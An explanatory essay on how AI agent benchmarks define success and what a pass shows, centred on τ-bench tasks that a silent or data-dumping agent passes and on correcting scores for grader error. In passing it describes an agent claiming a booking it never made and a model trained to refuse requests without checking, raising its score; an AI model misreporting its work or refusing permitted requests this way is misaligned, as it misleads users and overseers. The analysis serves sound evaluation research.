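# Success criteria in AI capability benchmarks and what passing them shows

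## What a success criterion is and what a benchmark score claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring what an AI system can do. Each task has a success criterion, the condition an attempt must meet to pass, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks the system passed. Many recent benchmarks test AI agents, models that use tools over many steps, on work such as fixing a bug in a program or booking a flight. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute, describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement instrument. It also says that consistent practices to support the validity of such evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

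Validity is a problem because a success criterion applies to one attempt at one task, while people want to draw a conclusion about the system's ability, meaning what it can do beyond the test. "Capability" means the same as "ability" here.

### The parts of a benchmark

In *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, the computer scientist Daniel Kang describes an agent asked to book a flight from San Francisco to Detroit. The agent works in an environment, perhaps a mock airline with a database of seats and passengers. A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides from the result whether the attempt meets the success criterion.

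The meaning of a benchmark score depends a good deal on how the designers word the success criterion. An agent may finish by telling the customer that the flight is booked. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes that message from the outcome, which is whether the database contains a reservation. A grader that reads only the message will pass an agent that says it booked the flight but didn't.

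The harness around a model consists of its tools, instructions, memory handling, and limits on time or steps. A benchmark score belongs to the model and harness together, because changing the harness can change the score while the model stays the same. The research organisation Epoch AI, whose analysis appears in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, swapped only the software that controls the agent and gives it tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real projects, this changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

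The counting rule comes last and turns many verdicts into one number. It sets how many attempts the system gets and how attempts without a verdict are treated. For instance, when OpenAI tested two of its models on SWE-bench, it could run only 477 of the 500 problems because of trouble with the test infrastructure. A model that solved 330 of the 477 would score 69% if the other 23 were excluded and 66% if they counted as failures.

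*ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, has fairly elaborate versions of all these parts. Ten of its tasks have their own code tests. For the other 90, a language-model judge, also working as an agent, opens the files that the tested agent created or changed and checks them against a list of true-or-false statements. Some statements concern correctness and others safety, such as whether the agent avoided a prohibited step. A run passes only if the judge finds every statement true. It does not pass if the judge finds any statement ambiguous, even if none is false.

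### From a pass to an ability

Someone who reads "the grader reported a pass" and concludes "the system has the ability" has made two inferences. The first goes from the grader's report to the claim that the system did the task, and the second from the task to the ability. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gave each a condition. Outcome validity holds when the grader reports a pass if and only if the system did the task. Task validity holds when a system can do the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. As a chain:

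ability ⇔ task done ⇔ grader reports a pass

Each double arrow contains two claims, so each link can fail in two ways. On the outcome side, a false accept is an attempt that counts as a pass although the system did not do the task, and a false reject is an attempt that counts as a failure although the system did it. On the task side, Zhu and colleagues describe shortcuts, which let a system without the ability succeed, and impossible tasks, which stop a system that has the ability from succeeding. They call these results "false positives" and "false negatives" too. The narrower terms are more useful for finding a fault, because a grader can judge every attempt correctly even when the task measures the wrong thing.

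Probably no task meets the "if and only if" standard exactly, because capable systems sometimes make mistakes and most abilities come in degrees. Where a benchmark cannot fully satisfy a condition, Zhu and colleagues ask its developers to report the weakness and estimate its effect. They assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

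Later benchmark designers have adopted both conditions, and their arguments show that task validity is harder to establish than outcome validity. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on the analysis and visualisation of scientific data, supports outcome validity with experiments that compare a model's grades with human ones. For task validity, it relies on design. The developers listed the field's core capabilities and labelled every task with the capability it should test. These labels record what each task was meant to test, but they don't show whether an agent could pass without using that capability, or whether a competent agent might fail for an unrelated reason. Settling that requires evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score can justifiably be read as a measure of the named ability.

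### A driving test with one criterion

A driving test could ask each candidate to drive ten routes through a town, with an undamaged car at the end of each route as the only success criterion. A candidate who has never driven could sit in the car without starting the engine until the time for each route ran out. The examiner would find no damage and record a pass each time, giving the candidate a score of 100%.

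The outcome link fails here. The task was to drive a route, but the candidate drove nowhere and the examiner still reported a pass each time, so all ten passes are false accepts. A more careful examiner would not have helped, because this one applied the criterion perfectly. The criterion is at fault because it covers one thing that should be true after a good drive, but not whether the candidate drove the route. If an examiner overlooked a dent, the false accept would come from the examiner's mistake, and the remedy would be a better examiner.

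If only the instruction changes, and the examiner now says "Keep this car undamaged for half an hour," the candidate who waits has done the task and correctly passes. The test still has outcome validity, because the examiner reports a pass if and only if the candidate has done the task. But it no longer has task validity, because someone who cannot drive can do this task as well as someone who can. The score therefore carries no information about driving, even though the records contain no false accepts.

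The candidate does the same thing in both versions. Which link fails depends on what the task was, and benchmark designers often don't make that clear. Some tasks in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, for example, ask for something that the rules forbid, and an agent that does nothing passes them. Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity in one part of their paper and a breach of the checks for outcome validity in another. The classification matters mainly for deciding how to fix the test. In the first driving test, the examiner can keep the task and add a criterion, such as reaching the end of the route, but in the second the task has to change.

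Both links can also fail in ways that penalize a good driver. Suppose a candidate drives the route without fault, but a hailstone dents the roof just before the inspection. The examiner records a failure, which is a false reject. Or suppose the examiner has added the second criterion, arrival at the end of the route, and the car has a flat battery. The examiner correctly fails every candidate for not arriving, including the best driver, because the task is impossible.

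Several of these faults occurred together in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. A researcher at the company found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the answer key held "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic gives no breakdown of the 53-point gain, and the new harness may account for a good part of it, so the gain does not measure false rejects alone.

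Whether a rejection is false can again depend on the wording of the task. On a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the designers had foreseen, but the grader recorded a failure. That looks like a false reject if the task was to serve the customer within the rules, but the grader was right if the task was to reach the end state the designers had in mind. *ShellBench* avoids some of this doubt by stating its requirements in the request. In 77 of its tasks, the user asks which files the agent used, and a criterion checks that the answer names them. An agent that leaves out the names has failed part of what the user asked for, even if the rest of its work is correct.

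Explaining why an attempt was scored as a failure requires examining the attempt itself. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate ordinary software. It first classifies each as a real failure of the agent, a mistake by the evaluator, a broken task, or a case with too little evidence to tell. Only the first is evidence against the agent. Because the sample contains only failures, the audit can estimate false rejects but not false accepts, which would require reviewing the recorded passes.

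### Why the two errors have different costs

People now use benchmark scores for decisions with quite different stakes. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that AI companies promote new models with these scores and customers use them to choose tools. Developers also use scores to judge whether a model has become dangerous. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, names both purposes in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), and gives the risk of misuse for cyberattacks as an example of the second. The guidance advises evaluators to settle the purpose first, because every later choice depends on it.

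One benchmark can serve both product announcements and risk assessment. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models, while tracking the same kind of ability was part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from its models. When the benchmark launched in August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* said evaluations needed examining partly because they might underestimate or overestimate performance in important risk categories. The company later audited the successor test, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says such flaws can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

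For a company buying a coding tool, a false accept is the worse error, because the company pays for software that does not do the work. In a test for dangerous abilities, a pass is the alarming result, so a false reject is worse. It may lead the developer to release, with weak safeguards, a model that can carry out a serious attack, whereas a false accept may lead it to restrict or delay a harmless model. *ShellBench* does not pass ambiguous runs, which is sensible caution for a buyer. In a test for cyberattack skills, the same rule would make missing a dangerous ability more likely.

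*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) works out a version of this problem for approving factory production processes. It defines λ as the cost of a false accept divided by the cost of a false reject. As λ rises, the approval rule becomes stricter, so the chance of approving a bad process falls and the chance of refusing a good one rises, most of all for processes close to the required level. In a test for dangerous abilities, λ would often be below 1 because missing an ability would be worse than wrongly reporting one, and this favors a lenient rule.

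This trade-off concerns how strictly an evaluator applies a criterion, and changing the strictness doesn't help if the criterion measures the wrong thing. Whether the driving examiner fails candidates for every scratch or forgives scratches shorter than a centimetre, the parked car passes. Checking the distance driven as well would remove that false accept without failing any good drivers.

How much error is acceptable in a score also depends on the score's purpose. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and its grader wrongly rejects 10% of the tasks a system did and wrongly accepts 25% of those it did not do. A system that did 60 tasks scores 54 + 10 = 64, and one that did 80 scores 72 + 5 = 77. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 13, but the order is still right, so a buyer who only wants the better of the two would choose correctly. A developer who has decided to act once a system can do more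 than 62 tasks would act on the first system by mistake, because it scored 64 but did only 60. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises experts to agree on such thresholds while they design a test, before any results can start a dispute, but agreeing early does not prevent this mistake if the threshold ignores the grader's errors.

Grading errors can change how systems rank, because the grader may not err at the same rate for every system. Zhu and colleagues report that 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were incorrect, because faulty program repairs could pass the tests.

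A lenient criterion, one that an attempt can meet while falling short of the task, can still be informative. Suppose every candidate in the driving test does drive all ten routes, through narrow streets lined with bollards. The examiner still checks only for damage, but the check now separates people who can steer through a tight gap from people who cannot. So we need to ask when such a criterion measures something and what it then measures. In the driving test, that may be driving skill or only a willingness to leave the car parked.

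## Criteria that an agent can meet by doing nothing or by answering everything

An agent can pass some τ-bench tasks by doing nothing. Most of these are among the benchmark's 50 airline tasks.

### How an airline task works

Each task starts with a database of flights, passengers and reservations, a written policy that the agent must follow, and tools for jobs such as searching for flights or changing a booking. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The agent talks with the customer and calls its tools, some of which only read the database while others change it.

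When the conversation ends, the grader compares the final database with the state that the correct series of tool calls would produce. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Matter of TASTE* that this method has the advantage of accepting any correct route to that state. Some tasks also list text that must appear in the agent's replies, such as a number the customer asked for. The grader searches the replies for that text and ignores everything else in them.

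This check is strict when a task calls for a change. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replayed recorded attempts through the official grader without running any model. A passing attempt scored 1. The same attempt scored 0 after the researchers corrupted the content of a single database write, and an attempt with a wrong answer in a required reply also scored 0.

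Some customers ask for things that the policy forbids. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund, and the agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. A benchmark without such requests would reward an agent that grants whatever the customer wants, which no airline could use. But when the agent should refuse, the correct tool calls don't change the database, so the reference state is the same as the starting state. An agent that does nothing therefore also matches the reference state.

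### What silence and data dumps score

Zhu and colleagues found that these impossible requests make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set, τ-bench's other group of tasks. An agent that returns an empty reply passes all of them. It therefore passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks, even though it cannot look up a reservation or interpret a ticket rule. That is a higher score than that of an agent built on GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model when τ-bench appeared in 2024, which passed 35%.

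A program like this is a trivial agent. It lacks the tested ability, and evaluators run it only to measure its score, which is the benchmark's floor. A floor matters less when it is far below the scores being interpreted. In retail, GPT-4o scored about 61%, so a floor of 6% changes the interpretation of that score little. The 6% is also slightly uncertain. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* counts 5 of 115 retail tasks (4.3%) that an empty attempt passes, because they require neither a database change nor any particular reply.

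Another trivial agent prints all the data it can reach. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the grader checks for a piece of text copied from the database, which can be as short as "4", and a complete printout contains it. Printing data doesn't change the database, so this agent also passes the impossible requests. In total, it passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Testing only the silent agent would have put the retail floor more than a third too low.

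Trivial agents are also perfectly consistent, which gives them an advantage on τ-bench's measure of reliability, pass^k, the chance that an agent passes a task on all of k attempts. The silent agent's airline score is 38% for every k. A later results table in the *τ-bench* repository lists GPT-4o at 42% for one attempt, 27.3% for two and 20% for four. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from 46% to 32.6% and then 22.5%. Both models score higher than the silent agent on a single attempt but lower when they have to pass two or more times.

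WebArena, which tests agents on copies of real websites, has a related fault. The reference answer to some of its tasks is "N/A", and the model that judges the replies accepts an empty one as correct. An agent that does nothing passes about 4.4% of the tasks this way. A better judge would fix this, because the criterion requires a particular answer and the agent gave none. On τ-bench's impossible requests, by contrast, the grader correctly applies a criterion that doesn't cover the agent's reply.

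### Why an agent that acts can score lower

GPT-4o's 35% shows something else about the impossible requests. It corresponds to an average of 17.5 tasks out of 50. If the agent had passed all 19 impossible requests, it would have scored at least 38%, so it must have failed some tasks that inaction passes. How many depends on how it did on the other 31 tasks. If it passed *a* of those, it passed 17.5 − *a* of the impossible ones and failed

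19 − (17.5 − *a*) = *a* + 1.5.

An agent that got this score by completing 10 of the possible requests would have failed 11.5 of the 19 impossible ones on average. The overall score does not determine *a*, so it does not show whether GPT-4o was bad at carrying out permitted changes or at refusing forbidden ones.

An agent can fail an impossible request only by changing the database, for instance by cancelling a ticket it should have left alone. Even a permitted change can make it fail if the designers had not foreseen it, as happened with Claude Opus 4.5's loophole.

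Some later models scored far below the silent agent. On Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, a public leaderboard, GPT-4.1 scored 16% and DeepSeek R1 scored 10%. If the leaderboard used the same 19 impossible requests, GPT-4.1 failed at least 11 of them and R1 at least 14. Poor restraint may explain these low scores, but some may also reflect formatting errors. τ-bench comes with four harnesses, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* notes that one of them ends the attempt when the agent writes a malformed tool call, while another tolerates the same error.

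The table below shows how four simplified agents would do on three kinds of task.

| Agent | Customer asks for a forbidden change | Customer asks for a permitted change | Customer asks a question with a short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Prints all the data | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Grants every request | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Looks up the facts and applies the policy | Pass | Pass | Pass |

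Only the last agent understands the ticket rules, but the other three perform very differently from one another in the first column. A criterion is near-vacuous if systems that lack an ability meet it about as often as systems that have the ability, so whether it is near-vacuous depends on which systems without the ability we compare. Passive agents can meet "Leave the database unchanged" without understanding the rules, but it is a demanding test for agents that try to please.

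A criterion can become easier to meet while its wording stays the same. Suppose a developer trains a model that readily grants requests to be more cautious, and the new version turns down many requests without checking the ticket. It will pass more of the tests with impossible requests, although the training added no information about the airline's rules.

### Do the impossible requests test restraint?

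A defender of τ-bench could accept all this and reply that nobody sells a customer-service agent that never answers. The agents people compare have tools and are built to help, and an airline needs to know whether they can refuse refunds that the rules forbid. On this view, the silent agent's 38% matters little in practice. The requests test whether an agent built to help can refuse when it should, and GPT-4o's failures show that this is hard.

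This is right about agents that act. GPT-4o's score means that the impossible requests did separate an agent that sometimes made the wrong change from one that would not have, so removing them would hide a serious kind of error. But the database check can't distinguish restraint from other reasons for making no change. It passes an agent that read the fare rules and refused, but also one that invented a reason for refusing or gave up because it couldn't find the reservation.

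An agent that refuses every request would fail the other 31 airline tasks, but a single average doesn't show this. An agent that passes all 19 impossible requests and nothing else scores 38%, the same as one that passes 7 impossible requests and 12 possible ones, though the two would behave very differently in an airline's service.

The defence gets stronger as the score rises. An agent that scores 90% has passed 45 tasks. At most 19 of those can be impossible requests, so it has carried out at least 26 of the 31 possible ones. It is clearly not passive, and its refusals probably reflect some grasp of the policy. At 50%, the same calculation shows only that the agent carried out at least 6 possible requests. Publishing separate pass rates for the two kinds of request would remove most of this uncertainty without changing the tasks.

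### Ways to repair the criterion

One fix is to pair each impossible request with a nearly identical possible one. For example, two customers might ask for the same cancellation in the same words, one with a refundable ticket and one with a non-refundable ticket. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing fails on the refundable ticket, and an agent that grants every request fails on the non-refundable one.

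The rule that both halves must pass is essential. Suppose an agent cannot tell the two requests apart and refuses each with probability *r*. It passes the forbidden request with probability *r* and the permitted one with probability at most 1 − *r*, because it must also make the change correctly. If the halves count separately, its average can reach (*r* + 1 − *r*)/2, which is 50% for any *r*. The silent agent would score 50%, up from its present 38%. If both halves must pass and the two decisions are independent, the agent's chance of passing is at most *r*(1 − *r*), which is never above 25% and is zero for an agent that always refuses or always agrees.

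Pairing also requires designers to write more tasks, and it lowers a competent agent's score. An agent that handles each half correctly 90% of the time passes about 81% of the pairs. The deciding fact must also appear only in the database. If the customer mentions the type of ticket in the first message, an agent can pass the pair without looking anything up.

Another fix is to check what the agent did before it refused. *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the project website of Zhu, Jin and colleagues, recommends measuring the process as well as the outcome. For a refund request, the criterion could require the agent to read the reservation before refusing. This would catch an agent that does nothing, but not a program that opens every reservation and then always refuses. It might also reject a good agent that found the same fact with a different tool.

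The criterion could instead require the agent to give the customer the correct reason. An agent that says nothing would then fail, but one could still pass by reciting the entire policy to every customer. To prevent this, the grader would have to accept only the reason that applies to the customer's ticket. Even then, an agent that always blames a non-refundable fare would be right whenever that rule applies. A paired test case in which the customer has a refundable ticket would show that the agent gives the same reason regardless of the ticket.

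The easiest remedy is to run trivial agents and publish their scores. The faulty tasks remain, but readers can see which scores need an explanation and correct for the score a trivial agent would get. Zhu and colleagues include this step in their checklist for benchmark developers. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, got credit for it, because its developers had reported the results of a plain search engine.

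*CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through behavioural experiments, includes a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. The developers ran it ten times on each task. After an early run they tightened two criteria, replaced one and dropped another, because random key presses met them too easily. In the published run, the script met each criterion in fewer than half of its sessions. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), in which agents must label large sets of data, fills in each missing prediction with an uninformative answer, such as a confidence of 0.5, so an agent that delivers nothing gets exactly the baseline score. The published results show how far each model scored above that baseline.

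The usefulness of a published floor depends on which trivial agents were used to set it. Random key presses suit *CogArena*, where every trial calls for a key press. For τ-bench, the obvious choices are an agent that says nothing and one that dumps data, and an agent that politely refuses every request would be worth adding.

### What τ-bench's successors changed

τ²-bench appeared in June 2025. Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, introduced a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has tools as well, and the agent has to guide the customer through the steps that solve a problem. Keren and colleagues note that the reference solutions in this domain list only actions that change something. An agent that does nothing should therefore fail any telecom task whose reference solution contains such an action. This avoids the problem in the new tasks, but it does not repair the old ones.

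The airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench have a partial version of the stated-reason check. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an attempt in these domains passes only if the database is correct and the agent has told the customer all the essential information. But Keren and colleagues report that in most tasks the checks on actions and communication do not count toward the main score. Both accounts can be true if most tasks list no information that the agent must give. In that case, a silent agent still passes when the customer's request is impossible.

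Later corrections dealt mainly with faulty answers. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page on the original airline set reports known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. HAL's page on the remaining 26 lists reasons for excluding the others, such as wrong passenger details, dates in the past, and reference solutions that cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling. The ability to pass by doing nothing is not one of the listed reasons, so an impossible request with a correct reference state can stay in the clean set.

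τ-Bench Verified, a corrected version of the tasks, has the same emphasis. Keren and colleagues compared it with the τ²-bench originals and set aside tasks with only minor fixes. They found that it changed an expected action or substantially rewrote the instructions in 8 of 50 airline tasks and 9 of 86 retail tasks.

In March 2026 Sierra released a third version of the benchmark, with corrections from Amazon's work on the verified tasks and from Anthropic. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes fixes to wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks, as well as tighter criteria. Future AGI, a vendor of evaluation tools, counts more than 75 task fixes. The announcement does not mention paired requests or a floor score. Success on the new banking tasks still depends on the final database, but Sierra's examples, such as freezing a card and opening a dispute, all require the agent to change something.

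Keren and colleagues come closest to pairing action with restraint in τ^c-Bench, a harder set of tasks that they generated from the τ²-bench domains. They add decoy records to the database, such as a flight on the right route that has no seats left. The agent has to choose the suitable flight and leave the decoy alone, so one task tests both action and restraint. They also make some simulated customers demand things that the policy forbids. The score still depends only on the final state of the database, but this is less of a problem when the agent has to change the database to reach that state.

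The do-nothing score still matters for reading recent results. Keren and colleagues tested five models on the corrected airline tasks, each with two different simulated customers, and reported how often the models passed a task in all three attempts. Six of the ten results are below 38%, including both GPT-5.2 results (34% and 36%). If the corrected set contains about as many impossible requests as the original, an agent that never replies would beat all six. Running an empty agent once would test this, and the agent needs no calls to a model.

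## How much a pass shows when agents without the ability also pass

An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, so an agent that passes 50% scores 12 points more. Neither 50% nor 12% is necessarily the share of tasks the second agent can do. A short equation gives a better estimate, but the obvious way to fill it in relies on an assumption that τ-bench's results contradict.

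### The score equation

Let *t* be the share of tasks that a system can do, *a* its chance of passing a task it can do, and *b* its chance of passing a task it cannot do. The first kind of task adds *ta* to the expected score *S* and the second kind adds (1 − *t*)*b*:

*S* = *ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*S* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

*a* and *b* reflect faults in both the task and the grader. A shortcut in the task raises *b*, as does a grader that accepts unfinished work. A grader that rejects good work lowers *a*, as do a capable system's occasional mistakes.

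The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect screening test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The rapid test detects about 94% of infections and gives a false positive for about 3% of uninfected people. The corrected estimate of the share infected is 2.4%. On these figures, more than half of the positive results were false, because almost everyone who took the test was uninfected.

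*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to answers graded by a language model. There, *t* is the share of answers that are correct, and *a* and *b* describe only the grader. The paper shows that the raw score is too high when *t* is below *b*/(*b* + 1 − *a*) and too low when *t* is above it. The grader in the earlier example wrongly rejects 10% of finished tasks and wrongly accepts 25% of unfinished ones, which puts this threshold at 0.25/0.35, or 71%. It therefore overrated the system that did 60 tasks and underrated the one that did 80.

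The correction changes a raw rate most when the rate is far from the turning point. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. It recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others, which puts the turning point at about 20%. The study's raw rates ranged from around 5% for some kinds of reviewer pair to around 20% for pairs of AI reviewers. The formula lowers a rate of 5% to about 2% and leaves a rate of 20% almost unchanged, so the correction widened the gap.

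### What a single pass shows

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system can do a task it has passed. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* sets out the medical version, the chance that someone with a positive test has the disease. In the notation used here it is

P(can do the task, given a pass) = *ta*/(*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*).

The rule is easier to use with odds. A pass multiplies the odds that the system can do the task by *a*/*b*, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. If *a* equals *b*, the ratio is 1 and the pass leaves the odds unchanged. A criterion is therefore near-vacuous to the extent that *a*/*b* is close to 1.

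The table assumes that a capable system always passes (*a* = 1) and that, before the test, there was an even chance that the system could do the task.

| Test and agent without the ability | *b* | *a*/*b* | Chance of ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, empty reply | 0.044 | 23 | 96% |
| τ-bench retail, empty reply | 0.06 | 17 | 94% |
| τ-bench airline, empty reply | 0.38 | 2.6 | 72% |
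| Driving test with a parked car | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The correction also fails in the last row, because its denominator is zero and every system gets the same score regardless of ability. Rogan and Gladen, as Edwards and colleagues recount, thought a procedure should be called a "test" only if it did better than chance. This requires *a* to be greater than *b*, so checking a parked car for dents would not qualify as a test of driving.

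A failure is also evidence, and under a lenient criterion it is often stronger evidence than a pass. If agents with the ability pass with probability *a* and agents without it pass with probability *b*, a failure multiplies the odds of ability by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.38, a pass multiplies the odds by about 2.4, while a failure divides them by 6.2. A criterion that is nearly useless for confirming an ability may therefore still be quite informative for ruling it out, provided that capable systems rarely fail.

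The airline ratio of 2.6 is an average over two kinds of task. For the silent agent, *b* is 1 on the 19 impossible requests and 0 on the other 31. Passing an impossible request therefore doesn't distinguish a competent agent from a silent one. A single pass on a permitted change is enough to rule out the silent agent. When it is known which tasks an agent passed, the separate values are more informative than the average.

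### Correcting the airline score

Take an agent that scores 50% on the airline tasks, and assume *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.38. Then

*t* = (0.50 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38) = 0.12/0.62 ≈ 0.19.

The 19% comes from the earlier count of 6 possible requests out of 31. The correction relies on the assumption that this share holds for all 50 tasks.

The estimate is also less certain than the score. If we treat the 50 tasks as a random sample of airline requests, the standard error of the score is √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 0.07. Dividing by *a* − *b* raises it to 0.07/0.62, or about 0.11. The range within two standard errors of 0.19 runs from just below zero to 0.42, so 50 tasks are too few to rule out that the agent can do none of them. Reducing the standard error to 0.07 would take about 130 tasks.

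This calculation treats 0.38 as exactly known. If an evaluator had estimated it from 50 attempts by agents without the ability, Edwards and colleagues' fuller variance formula would give a standard error of about 0.14. Adding test tasks does not remove the error from estimating this rate. Lee and colleagues consider a grader with *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.3 and a raw score of 30%. Even with unlimited test data, they need about 200 human-labeled answers to get a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 points.

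GPT-4o's score of 35% causes a worse problem:

*t* = (0.35 − 0.38)/0.62 ≈ −0.05.

Minus 5% can't be the true share of tasks an agent can do. In a random sample, bad luck can push an estimate slightly below zero, and Lee and colleagues cut off any part of their interval below 0 or above 1. But luck in the choice of tasks can't explain this result, because GPT-4o and the silent agent faced the same 50 tasks.

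Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible estimate arises when the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed result for any true value. The faulty assumption here is that every agent passes the tasks that inaction passes. GPT-4o failed some of them, so its own *b* was lower than 0.38. Rounding the estimate up to zero would hide this and wrongly suggest that GPT-4o could do nothing.

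The estimates depend heavily on *b*. With *b* = 0.1, the estimate for GPT-4o becomes 28%, and the estimate for the agent that scored 50% rises from 19% to 44%, although neither agent's score has changed. According to the medical paper *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the correction requires unbiased estimates of a test's accuracy "for the given application". A floor from a silent agent gives the right *b* for silent agents, but there is no reason to expect that value to be right for an agent that acts.

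An evaluator could get a more suitable value by deleting the fare rules from the policy and running the same agent again. The agent would still talk to customers and call its tools, but it would have to guess which cancellations the airline allows. Its pass rate on the impossible requests would be a reasonable estimate of *b* on those requests for agents of that kind. A model that tends to refuse requests would guess differently from one that tends to grant them, so each would need its own run. The evaluator would need a separate figure for the permitted requests, where guessing helps much less because the agent still has to make the right change.

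### When a lenient criterion ranks systems correctly

People often use a benchmark only to find out which of two systems is better, and for that they may not need *b* at all. If *a* and *b* are the same for both systems, subtracting one score equation from the other gives

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = (*a* − *b*)(*t*₁ − *t*₂).

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) derive this relation for model judges in *Balanced Accuracy*. The expected scores put systems in the right order whenever *a* is greater than *b*, but the true gap between systems is multiplied by *a* − *b*, which statisticians call Youden's J. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.38, a true gap of 20 points appears as about 12. A lenient criterion can therefore rank systems correctly while overstating what all of them can do, but noise may hide a small true gap.

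The same factor, *a* − *b*, is a better guide to a grader's usefulness than overall accuracy. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% broke a rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the other responses, while the second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge was more accurate overall, at 90% against 85%, mainly because most responses broke no rule. But *a* − *b* was 0.61 for the first judge and 0.49 for the second, so the first would preserve more of the difference between two models.

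All this depends on *a* and *b* being equal across systems. Suppose one agent can do 40% of the tasks and passes 10% of the rest, while another can do only 30% but passes 38% of the rest. With *a* = 1, the first scores 0.40 + 0.06 = 46% and the second 0.30 + 0.27 = 57%. The weaker agent scores 11 points higher because it passes a larger share of the tasks it cannot do. Training a model to be more cautious could have this effect on τ-bench, since it can raise *b* on the impossible requests.

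A difference in *a* can also reverse a ranking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this with real models. Fiedler removed the final answer letter from models' responses to multiple-choice questions in the benchmark MMLU-Pro, then had a judge model decide whether the reasoning led to the right answer. The answer key showed which responses were actually correct. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%, but the judge, Mistral Large, passed 69.9% of Gemma's responses and 82.6% of Qwen's. Gemma's lead of about 5 points became a deficit of nearly 13. The judge passed most of both models' wrong answers, 65% of Gemma's and 61% of Qwen's. The main difference was in the correct answers, where it passed 99% of Qwen's but only 75% of Gemma's.

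Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with a single pair of error rates made the estimated gap between the models less accurate. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and used them for both models, as an evaluator might do to avoid labelling answers from each new model. Gemma's deficit grew from 13 points to 33, because the correction divides the gap by *a* − *b*, here about 0.38, even if the gap has the wrong sign. With separate rates for each model, the estimated gap was close to zero, but its 95% interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

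Fiedler had more success with a method called PPI++. It starts from the share of correct answers in a labelled sample from each model and uses the judge only to adjust that share, giving the adjustment less weight when the judge is poor. In biology it put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points when the true lead was 5. The estimate came mostly from the labelled answers, which suggests that an evaluator with a judge this weak may do better to spend the money on labels.

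A correct gap between two scores doesn't prove that the judge is sound, either. On law questions, Mistral Large put Gemma ahead by 2.5 points, close to the true lead of 2.6, but it scored both models about 39 points too high. Its *a* − *b* was below 0.2 for each model, so with equal error rates the true lead should have shrunk to less than half a point. Fiedler attributes the accurate gap to errors that cancelled by chance. He recommends that evaluators report *a* − *b* for each model, and the difference between the two values with a confidence interval, before they use one correction for both. The gap can still be wrong when that interval includes zero, as it did in mathematics, where Mistral Large put Gemma almost 5 points behind although the two models were practically level.

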